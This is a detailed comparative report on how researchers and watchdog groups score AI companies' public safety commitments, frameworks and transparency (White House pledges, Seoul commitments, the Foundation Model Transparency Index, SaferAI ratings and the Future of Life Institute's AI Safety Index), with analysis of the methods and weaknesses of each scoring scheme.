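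| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protection of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The averages don't show the large differences between indicators within a commitment. On information sharing, all 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered all the risks the commitment lists, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Every company published its model's capabilities, which also helps market the model.

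The overall score gives public reporting more than three times the weight of rewards for reporting flaws, because the White House text on public reporting produced more indicators. If all eight commitments count equally, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft moves slightly ahead of Google, but OpenAI stays first and Apple last.

### One commitment worked through: protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies promised to protect proprietary and unreleased weights, and Wang and colleagues drew three indicators from the text of that promise: a secure environment for storing and working with the weights, a programme to detect insider threats (staff who might steal or leak the weights), and access limited to people whose job requires it.

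Five developers earned points:

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

The scores depend on fine distinctions. Anthropic got its first point for describing security measures specifically for model weights, such as requiring two people to approve an action. It got the second because its safety framework indicates that an insider risk programme exists. It missed the third because the framework discusses access management tools but doesn't specifically state that they restrict access to weights. OpenAI got that point because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources and had named weights among them. Amazon missed the point on insiders because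 the researchers found nothing specific to Nova, its main family of models. Salesforce sells insider threat detection, but it got a zero because nothing it had published showed that it used the service to protect its own AI.

Ten other companies scored zero on all three indicators: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

The paper has two averages, both poor, because it scores the sixteenth company, the data analytics firm Palantir, in two ways. The abstract's average of 17% counts Palantir among 11 companies at zero. In the detailed scores, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default because, to their knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Without Palantir, the average is about 18%.

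Some of the zeros are less serious than they look. Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI had already released the weights of leading models for anyone to download, so nobody needed to steal them. These companies would still have had newer models to protect before release, so the promise still mattered for them, but less than it did for OpenAI.

Default points have a bigger effect on the watermarking commitment. Half of the 16 companies made no models that produce audio or images, and they got all four points because they had nothing to watermark. Those points added 13 percentage points to their overall scores, as much as Apple earned in total. Without the watermarking indicators, Anthropic's score would drop from 80% to 77%. Palantir got half of its 14 points by default, including three for weights. Leaving inapplicable indicators out of a company's average would have been clearer. Wang and colleagues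 attribute the underlying problem to the design of the commitments, since the White House asked companies with very different businesses to make the same promises. They recommend tailoring future commitments to a company or to its role in the supply chain.

### When silence counts as evidence

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score zero on them.

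What we can infer from a score of zero depends on the kind of promise. Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, work best when outsiders know about them, so a company that runs one has good reason to advertise it. Eight companies scored zero on this promise, and most of them probably had no bounty that clearly covered their AI systems. We can't be certain, because some programmes are by invitation only, as one of Anthropic's was.

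Readers can infer much less from a company's silence about insider threats. A company that explains how it watches its staff may help a disloyal employee avoid detection, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it. They also note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more with little risk. That argument seems right, at least for disclosing that a security programme exists. Anthropic earned its point just by indicating that it had one, and it is hard to see how a thief could use that fact. The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold a programme's details, but a weaker reason not to mention the programme at all.

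Scores of one are open to doubt too. The researchers did not test whether OpenAI's access controls work or whether Anthropic's insider programme has ever caught anyone. A company that describes a control but rarely uses it scores higher than one that uses it every day but never mentions it. The 53% average could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of what companies do.

It is also unclear when the promises applied. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, while the September version covered those more powerful than the company's own best. A company that released nothing better could argue that its promise had never taken effect. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each company's leading model at the end of 2024, which is reasonable but their own interpretation of the text.

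The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models before July 2023 gets the same credit as one that began because of its promise. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did about each part of it. They praise Anthropic for keeping a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its commitments. Such a page saves outsiders from searching hundreds of documents and gives them specific claims to test, though it doesn't prove that the company did what it describes.

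### Who kept the Seoul promise to publish

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework avoids much of this difficulty. If no one can find a signatory's framework, the company has broken the promise, whatever it does in private.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen signatories at the 10 February 2025 deadline. On its Seoul Commitment Tracker, Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The group found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment in public.

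The Midas Project based those grades on what the documents contained as well as whether and when companies published them. It criticised every company's risk thresholds as vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta and xAI both appear on METR's later list of companies with a published framework, while Mistral does not. The grades are one organisation's opinion, and it would be better to judge late or missing publication separately from weak content.

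Counting documents has the opposite fault, because a framework that commits a company to very little gets full credit. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That framework counts as published, although the Seoul text has no exception for companies whose rivals do less.

The twelve publishers in METR's December 2025 count were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but Nvidia and Magic were among the original sixteen signatories. *Second key update* (2025), the Australian government's edition of a report by independent experts, also puts the number at twelve and adds that implementation "can be mixed".

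Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, but only three of the nine from other countries had: Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also reports. These numbers are small, so one or two new frameworks would change the comparison.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent check but covers fewer companies. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and covers nine developers. Seven had signed in Seoul, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had never signed. Five of the seven signatories had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu) had not, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

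Mistral and Z.ai are therefore the clearest cases of companies that broke their promise. The evidence is older for the other four signatories that METR listed without a framework, such as MiniMax and Inflection AI. Any of these companies could have published a short document explaining that their models were too far behind the frontier for the commitments to matter, if that was their reason. Cohere and Naver published frameworks even though they don't lead the field either.

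The Future of Life Institute also listed Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's status, at least, is based on its own answer to a survey.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a company discloses about its main foundation model, a large general-purpose model that people build other products on. Each of the index's 100 indicators covers one kind of information about the resources that go into the model (such as data, computing power and labour), the model itself (including its risks), or how people use it after release. A company gets a point for each kind of information it discloses, even if the information is unflattering.

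*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

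Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release. Most published some safety test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it ran. This matters for safety tests too, because a model that was trained on the test questions may do well without being any safer.

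The scoring can depend on fairly small differences in wording, as it did in the White House study. One indicator covers how a developer acquires its training data. The Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awards the point for a passage that describes the company's web crawler and lists public web pages, third-party data, labelling services and paid contractors, users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives a zero for a passage that mentions public information, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The two passages describe many of the same sources, but Anthropic's is more specific.

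### How far the fall in transparency is real

The drop from 58 to 40 looks like a sharp decline, but three things besides company behaviour changed between the two editions.

The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the first, but Wan and colleagues revised them heavily for 2025. They added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models, and monitoring, and merged or split many old ones. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could lose points because the new indicators cover different ones.

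The companies assessed also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were added in 2025, and none of them scored above the middle group, which averaged 36.

How the researchers gathered evidence also changed, and this may matter most. In 2024 every company on the index submitted a report, and anything it disclosed there counted as public. On average, each company revealed new information on almost 17 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise from 37 to 58. In 2025 six companies, including Mistral, submitted no report, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Part of Mistral's 37-point fall may therefore reflect the missing report rather than the withdrawal of any document.

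Even so, the decline is probably real for some companies. Anthropic didn't submit a report either and lost only 5 points, so a missing report doesn't always lower a score by much. Meta took part and still lost 29 points, while OpenAI lost 14, Google 6 and Amazon 2. They were all scored against the same new list, so a harder list alone cannot explain why Meta fell so much further than Amazon. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second to last in 2025.

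The best evidence is facts that a company published and later withheld, because these don't depend on how the index scores companies. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, along with its energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025, it disclosed none of the three for its newer model, even though the company was among the index's top scorers. Comparing companies within the 2025 edition is much more reliable than comparing the average score across years.

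Those comparisons partly measure how much effort companies put into the index, since those that wrote their own reports and discussed their scores with the researchers did considerably better. This makes the score a weaker measure of how open a company normally is, but the process also does some good, because companies released facts for it that they had never published.

### Why the rankings disagree

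A company can do well in one document audit and badly in another, as four developers show.

| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Seoul framework published, December 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 53% | No, only a summary of existing practices | 95 |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | No | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | Yes | 14 |

IBM is the most transparent company on the index, yet it never published the framework for severe risks that it promised in Seoul. xAI did publish one, but it shares last place for transparency. These results are compatible because the index mostly scores disclosures about how a company builds and distributes its model, such as where the data came from. A company can disclose all of that without deciding what it would do if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Similarly, the members of the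 Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places in the White House study but placed in the middle of the transparency index. Which company is most open about safety therefore depends on which facts the reader needs.

The results of document audits also depend on which product the documents describe. Many companies now sell agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by browsing the web, running code or operating other software. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that only four had formal safety documents of their own. The other 26 may run on models with good model cards, but developers may have tested those models mainly by asking them questions. A model's refusals in a chat window are limited evidence of how it will behave once it can send emails, make purchases and delete files.

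## Scoring companies' safety frameworks against risk management practice

A company that publishes a safety framework keeps one part of its Seoul promise, but the framework may commit it to very little. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has graded the content of these frameworks. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026), scored the same twelve frameworks that METR counted. METR recorded whether a framework contained an element, while SaferAI also judged how detailed and firm each commitment was. Stelling also led the separate comparison of company practice with the EU code.

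The scheme has 65 weighted indicators in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. For each of the 780 scores across twelve companies, the researchers published their reasoning, the relevant quotations from the company's framework and a suggested improvement. Scores run from 0%, where the framework doesn't mention the matter, to 100%, where the commitment is exemplary. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

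One indicator, for example, is whether a company describes the most risk it will accept. Meta scored 75% because its framework lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. Google DeepMind scored 10% because its framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining that phrase.

The indicators adapt practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They come from a model framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, and three of the study's six authors helped write that proposal. The scores therefore measure companies against SaferAI's own adaptation of these practices, which no industry body has adopted as a standard.

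### How a sound framework would work

The analysis part of the model has four steps:

1. The company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Ideally this combines a probability with a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.
2. It chooses something it can measure that shows when the risk has risen, and sets a threshold for it. Usually this is a capability threshold. The study's term for the measure is a "key risk indicator".
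3. For each of those thresholds, it sets a minimum level that its safeguards must reach, also in measurable terms (a "key control indicator"). It explains why safeguards at that level would keep the remaining risk below the tolerance, with some margin for error.
4. If the safeguards fall short, it halts development or deployment until they are good enough.

The Seoul commitments have a similar outline. SaferAI's model is stricter because SaferAI expects the company to put numbers on the tolerance and justify the link between the second and third steps. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can see that a company has set a threshold but cannot tell whether that threshold is at the right level.

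### A cyberattack example

Meta's framework contains an unusually concrete scenario in which a model attacks a company's network from start to finish without human help, even though the network is fully patched and follows best security practice. The ability to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional would make this possible.

Suppose a developer built a full set of rules around that scenario. Stelling and colleagues use the tolerance and the 1% limit below as illustrations, and the other numbers are invented.

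- Tolerance: less than a 1% chance per year that the model causes more than $500 million in damage. The developer estimates that a model with professional hacking ability and no safeguards would carry a 20% chance.
- Sign of risk: the model solves at least half of a set of professional-level hacking challenges.
- Safeguard level: fewer than 1% of jailbreaks, attempts to trick the model into helping, succeed.
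- Halt: if testers get through in 3% of attempts, the developer holds the model back.

If an attacker can try only once, a 1% success rate cuts the yearly risk from 20% to 0.2%, which is within the tolerance. If the attacker can make 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The yearly risk is then almost 13%, far above the tolerance. If the developer bans accounts after five attempts, the attacker's chance drops to 4.9% and the yearly risk to 0.98%, which is just acceptable, but an attacker who opened a second account would raise the risk above the tolerance.

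The same jailbreak rate can therefore be acceptable or far too high, depending on how well the company monitors its users. This is why the model includes a reasoned link between the danger and the safeguards. No company scored above 50% for providing one.

### The scores

The table gives the scores in each group. The last row shows the "peer ceiling", the study's term for what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each indicator.

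| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
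| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The paper's discussion and conclusion give the overall ceiling as 51%, which seems to be a mistake. That figure uses 28% as the ceiling for analysing risks, but 28% is OpenAI's score, the highest of any single company. Under the study's own weights, combining all the best commitments gives 39% for analysing risks and 54% overall.

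The ceiling is the most useful number in the study because it is based only on commitments that already exist in some AI company's framework, so it doesn't depend on whether an AI company can match a nuclear operator. A typical company could triple its score by adopting its peers' commitments.

Some of the best commitments come from companies that few people consider AI leaders. On 24 of the 65 indicators, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI has the top score. Cohere came last overall but has the top score, 75%, for how it picks out the most likely and most severe risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn, or that companies with weaker models may find it easy to make ambitious promises that they don't expect to have to keep. Both explanations are probably partly true.

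SaferAI released an earlier round of these ratings in July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even Anthropic was far from strong practice, and the Future of Life Institute summarised the results as weak to very weak at all twelve companies. The revised study still covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with one that drops the promise to pause unilaterally, so the top-scoring framework is no longer in force.

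### Tolerances and thresholds that nobody can measure

Every company scored below 25% for setting a risk tolerance. Several frameworks describe how much harm would be too much. xAI's uses more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But no company says what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that, a 1-in-10 chance of a thousand deaths would fit the same definition as a 1-in-a-million chance, even though the risks are very different.

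The signs of rising risk are usually vague too. Many thresholds depend on "meaningful uplift", a noticeable increase in what an attacker can do, with no definition of how much is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is more precise. A model crosses it if a generation's worth of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts several months.

Companies' targets are least measurable for safeguards against misuse. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical target, such as a maximum jailbreak rate. Targets for securing model weights are more measurable. Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to security levels published by the research organisation RAND, and Amazon names the encryption standards it uses. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow from established cybersecurity practice to secure weights, but have no such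 precedent for safeguards on what a model will do.

Companies also scored poorly on dangers that are harder to anticipate. None scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk that aren't already on its list. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because the frameworks mostly describe research that the companies hope to do. This may accurately reflect the state of the science, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable model stays under control. But a company could therefore reach its highest capability threshold with no specified safeguard to apply.

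### "May consider" and "as appropriate"

A company can't break a promise that it "may" pause development. xAI, for instance, says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". It still tied with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for the top score on commitments to halt, 50%. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions under its framework, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study and lost points because some of the new wording was looser.

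The case for flexibility is reasonable because companies are still learning which tests and safeguards work, and a rigid rule written in 2025 might force a bad decision in 2027. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company develop its own methods. But it doesn't suit one that outsiders use to hold the company to account, which is a role the EU code and California's SB 53 now give frameworks.

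The California law may also encourage vagueness. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so writing "will" instead of "may" adds legal risk. The researchers respond that this risk is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. That is a fair argument for why companies should make firm commitments, but they still have an incentive to avoid them.

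### Risk measured against competitors

Several companies judge their models partly by what rivals have released. Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold does this, and Google DeepMind's framework allows it to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Under the version of Anthropic's framework in the study, if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

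This reasoning works for one company at a time. If a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, withholding a second model that has it prevents little harm. But when all the companies reason this way, total risk keeps rising even though each follows its own rules. One company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second matches it because the added risk is small, and a third compares itself with both. A fixed risk tolerance would stop the increase, but no company can solve the problem alone by rewriting its framework. As the Frontier Model Forum has argued, a careful company that adopted a fixed tolerance would be at a disadvantage if its rivals carried on.

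### Governance and audit

The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is widest in governance, at 55 points (20% against 75%), and is only 22 points in risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies have yet to adopt governance practices they could copy from banks and nuclear operators, which have long had risk officers, board committees and internal audits. The methods needed for risk analysis, by contrast, may not exist yet.

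Different companies follow different good practices. Only G42 has a dedicated risk committee of managers. OpenAI has a board committee on safety, and its board can reverse the leadership's decisions. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Nvidia commits to regular safety drills.

Checks on whether companies follow their own rules are much rarer. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which staff who are independent of those managing the risks examine how well the process works. G42 promises yearly external audits. Anthropic promises outside reviews roughly once a year but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had completed a risk assessment without judging whether the assessment was right. All twelve scored zero for a commitment not to interfere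 with what external evaluators report.

### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues agree that the low scores may be natural, and they call their standard aspirational. AI is a young industry, and many people would object to holding it to the standards of aviation, which has had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues chose the standard because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. They add that learning from accidents is a poor plan when a single accident could be irreversible.

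This reply is stronger for some indicators than for others. A company can appoint a risk officer without any new science, and it can state a risk tolerance without accident data, because a tolerance is a choice about how much risk to accept. But proving that a model stays within that tolerance requires a reliable estimate of the risk, which often nobody can provide. An overall score of 18% therefore combines measures that companies could adopt next month with others that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Two of the SaferAI researchers, Murray and Papadatos, also contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which covers what the field has yet to solve.

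Like the White House scores, these are based on what companies write rather than what they do. A company can even earn credit for a clear capability threshold that is set far too high to identify a dangerous model. The researchers concede both points, but reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly and that only independent audits could show whether companies follow them.

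Scoring also involves judgement. One researcher made the first assessment for three of the groups and another for governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores. Unlike Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, the paper gives no rate of agreement between independent scorers. The researchers' main defence is that anyone can read the reasons for the scores and disagree. The paper has some inconsistencies, such as scores of 10%, 25% and 50% in different places for G42's commitment on internal audit. It also discloses that SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

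Small differences in rank therefore mean little. The order near the top depends partly on governance counting for a quarter of the total. If governance were excluded, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly places Anthropic first overall but OpenAI ahead on risk assessment. The low scores across the industry are much more robust than the ranking, since even a generous scorer would struggle to give a framework credit for a probability it doesn't include.

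## Expert panels that grade companies: the AI Safety Index

Document audits and framework ratings cover what companies write about themselves. A panel of experts can also consider evidence such as lawsuits, test results and how a company treats staff who raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute has used such a panel for its AI Safety Index since 2024. The wider range of evidence makes the grades harder to check. Unlike SaferAI, which explained every score, the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed.

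### How the panel reaches its grades

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. The process has four steps:

1. The institute's staff choose the companies. They look mainly for developers of the most capable models, partly by their rank on a public leaderboard called Arena, and include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.
2. Staff gather evidence from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. For this edition they stopped on 3 June 2026. They sort the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain.
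3. Seven outside experts read the sheets and give each company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise.
4. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

Each letter grade has a short description. For safety frameworks, a C means a basic document that outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance, and an F means no credible framework. The standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could earn an A.

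Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, which can make a large difference to the grades. It probably did for current harms, where Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F, although their models had identical average scores on three of the test suites in the evidence (0.87, 0.77 and 0.57 out of 1). The reviewers may have graded xAI lower because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of real people, including minors, for which they criticised the company in their comments. Most people would probably agree that this matters more than a benchmark score, but the index's rules also allowed reviewers to give more weight to the test suites and grade the two companies much closer together.

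### The Summer 2026 grades

| Developer | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
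| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The risk assessment domain covers the tests that companies have run on their current models. The three leaders all test for dangerous abilities in some depth and use outside testers, while the lowest-ranked companies publish almost nothing. The panel also found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely before outside tests ended. The institute's report states that no company ran a human uplift trial on the models it assessed. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. But the evidence for Google DeepMind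 lists early results from an outside laboratory's uplift trial, which may have used an earlier model.

The reviewers assessed current harms by weighing test results against incidents and lawsuits. OpenAI and Google face claims that their chatbots contributed to suicides, and Meta lost a $375 million jury case over children's safety. This edition added military use as an indicator. The panel criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its model and an American strike on a school in Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Z.ai and Alibaba deny American allegations of ties to the Chinese military.

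The safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but the panel does its own grading. The panel and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Because they share indicators and evidence, their agreement supports the ranking less than two separate studies would. Like SaferAI, the reviewers mainly complain that few thresholds are measurable and that it is often unclear who has the authority to stop a release.

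The panel gave its lowest grades for existential safety, which covers how companies prepare for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine companies got an F. An A requires a strategy with quantitative safeguards, and the institute's staff found no public quantitative plan at any company. The top-scoring companies did better mainly because they do and support more research. The staff counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, but only nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other four. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the previous edition, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, as wanting proof that the annual risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors.

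Governance grades depended largely on whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the panel marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it.

Grades were highest for information sharing. Only Anthropic published both a full description of how it wants its models to behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation.

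Mistral came last and Meta fourth, although Mistral signed the EU code and Meta refused to. Signatures affect only a few indicators in one of the six domains, so a company that signs everything and publishes little can still score very low.

### How much depends on rounding

Anthropic's six domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The two differ because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores and rounds them to letters only for display. Every company's published score is higher than the average of its converted grades. Rounding the published scores to the nearest letter would also produce different overall grades.

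| Developer | Published score | Average of the six letters | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | F | D- |
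| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | F | F |

The institute appears to round down both domain and overall grades. The clearest example is Alibaba, which scored 0.98 in the Winter 2025 edition and got a D-, although a D is worth 1.0. Rounding down is reasonable if each value is the minimum for its letter, and the institute does call the values "grade boundaries". But six of the nine overall grades would be higher with ordinary rounding.

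The rounding affects one of the edition's main findings. The Future of Life Institute argues that inadequate safety is a global problem because three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. With ordinary rounding, only Mistral would fail, but the broader claim would still hold because companies in all three regions scored low.

The report gives OpenAI two different grades for the same score of 2.28. The grade is a C in the scorecard and the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, but a C+ in the results section. Someone may have rounded down in one place and to the nearest grade in the other. The press used the lower grade, as in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The scorecard also shows OpenAI falling from a C+ in the previous edition, though its score dropped by only 0.03.

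The numerical scores are therefore better than the letters for comparing companies, but two decimal places make them look more exact than they are. If one of four reviewers in a domain lowers a company's grade by one step, from a C to a C-, the domain score falls by 0.075 and the overall score by about 0.013. That is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba, so one such change could swap fifth and sixth place. Closing the 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta would take far more.

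### Four editions since 2024

The index has gained one company in each new edition. In the first, in 2024, seven experts graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai. Meta got an F and xAI a D-, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. DeepSeek joined in the Summer 2025 edition. Hardin (2025) announced for the institute, in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind in that edition. The Winter 2025 edition added Alibaba Cloud and used 35 indicators and eight reviewers. Mistral joined in Summer 2026.

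The last two editions are the safest to compare because 35 of the 37 indicators stayed the same. The two new indicators, on military use and major safety incidents, are both in the current harms domain. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
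| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |

The institute's summary highlights Meta, which rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek was already near the bottom and lost only one place, although its score fell slightly more than xAI's. The five companies below the leaders were within 0.2 points of each other in Winter 2025, so small changes in score could easily change their ranks.

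Part of this movement may come from cooperation with the institute rather than from safety practice. Meta answered the company survey for this edition but not for the previous one, while xAI did the opposite. Meta also published a longer safety framework in April 2026, so the survey doesn't fully explain its rise. xAI's framework had not changed since August 2025, but its grade for safety frameworks slipped from D+ to D. The grading standard therefore shifted slightly, either because the new panel was a little stricter or because reviewers now expected more from the same document.

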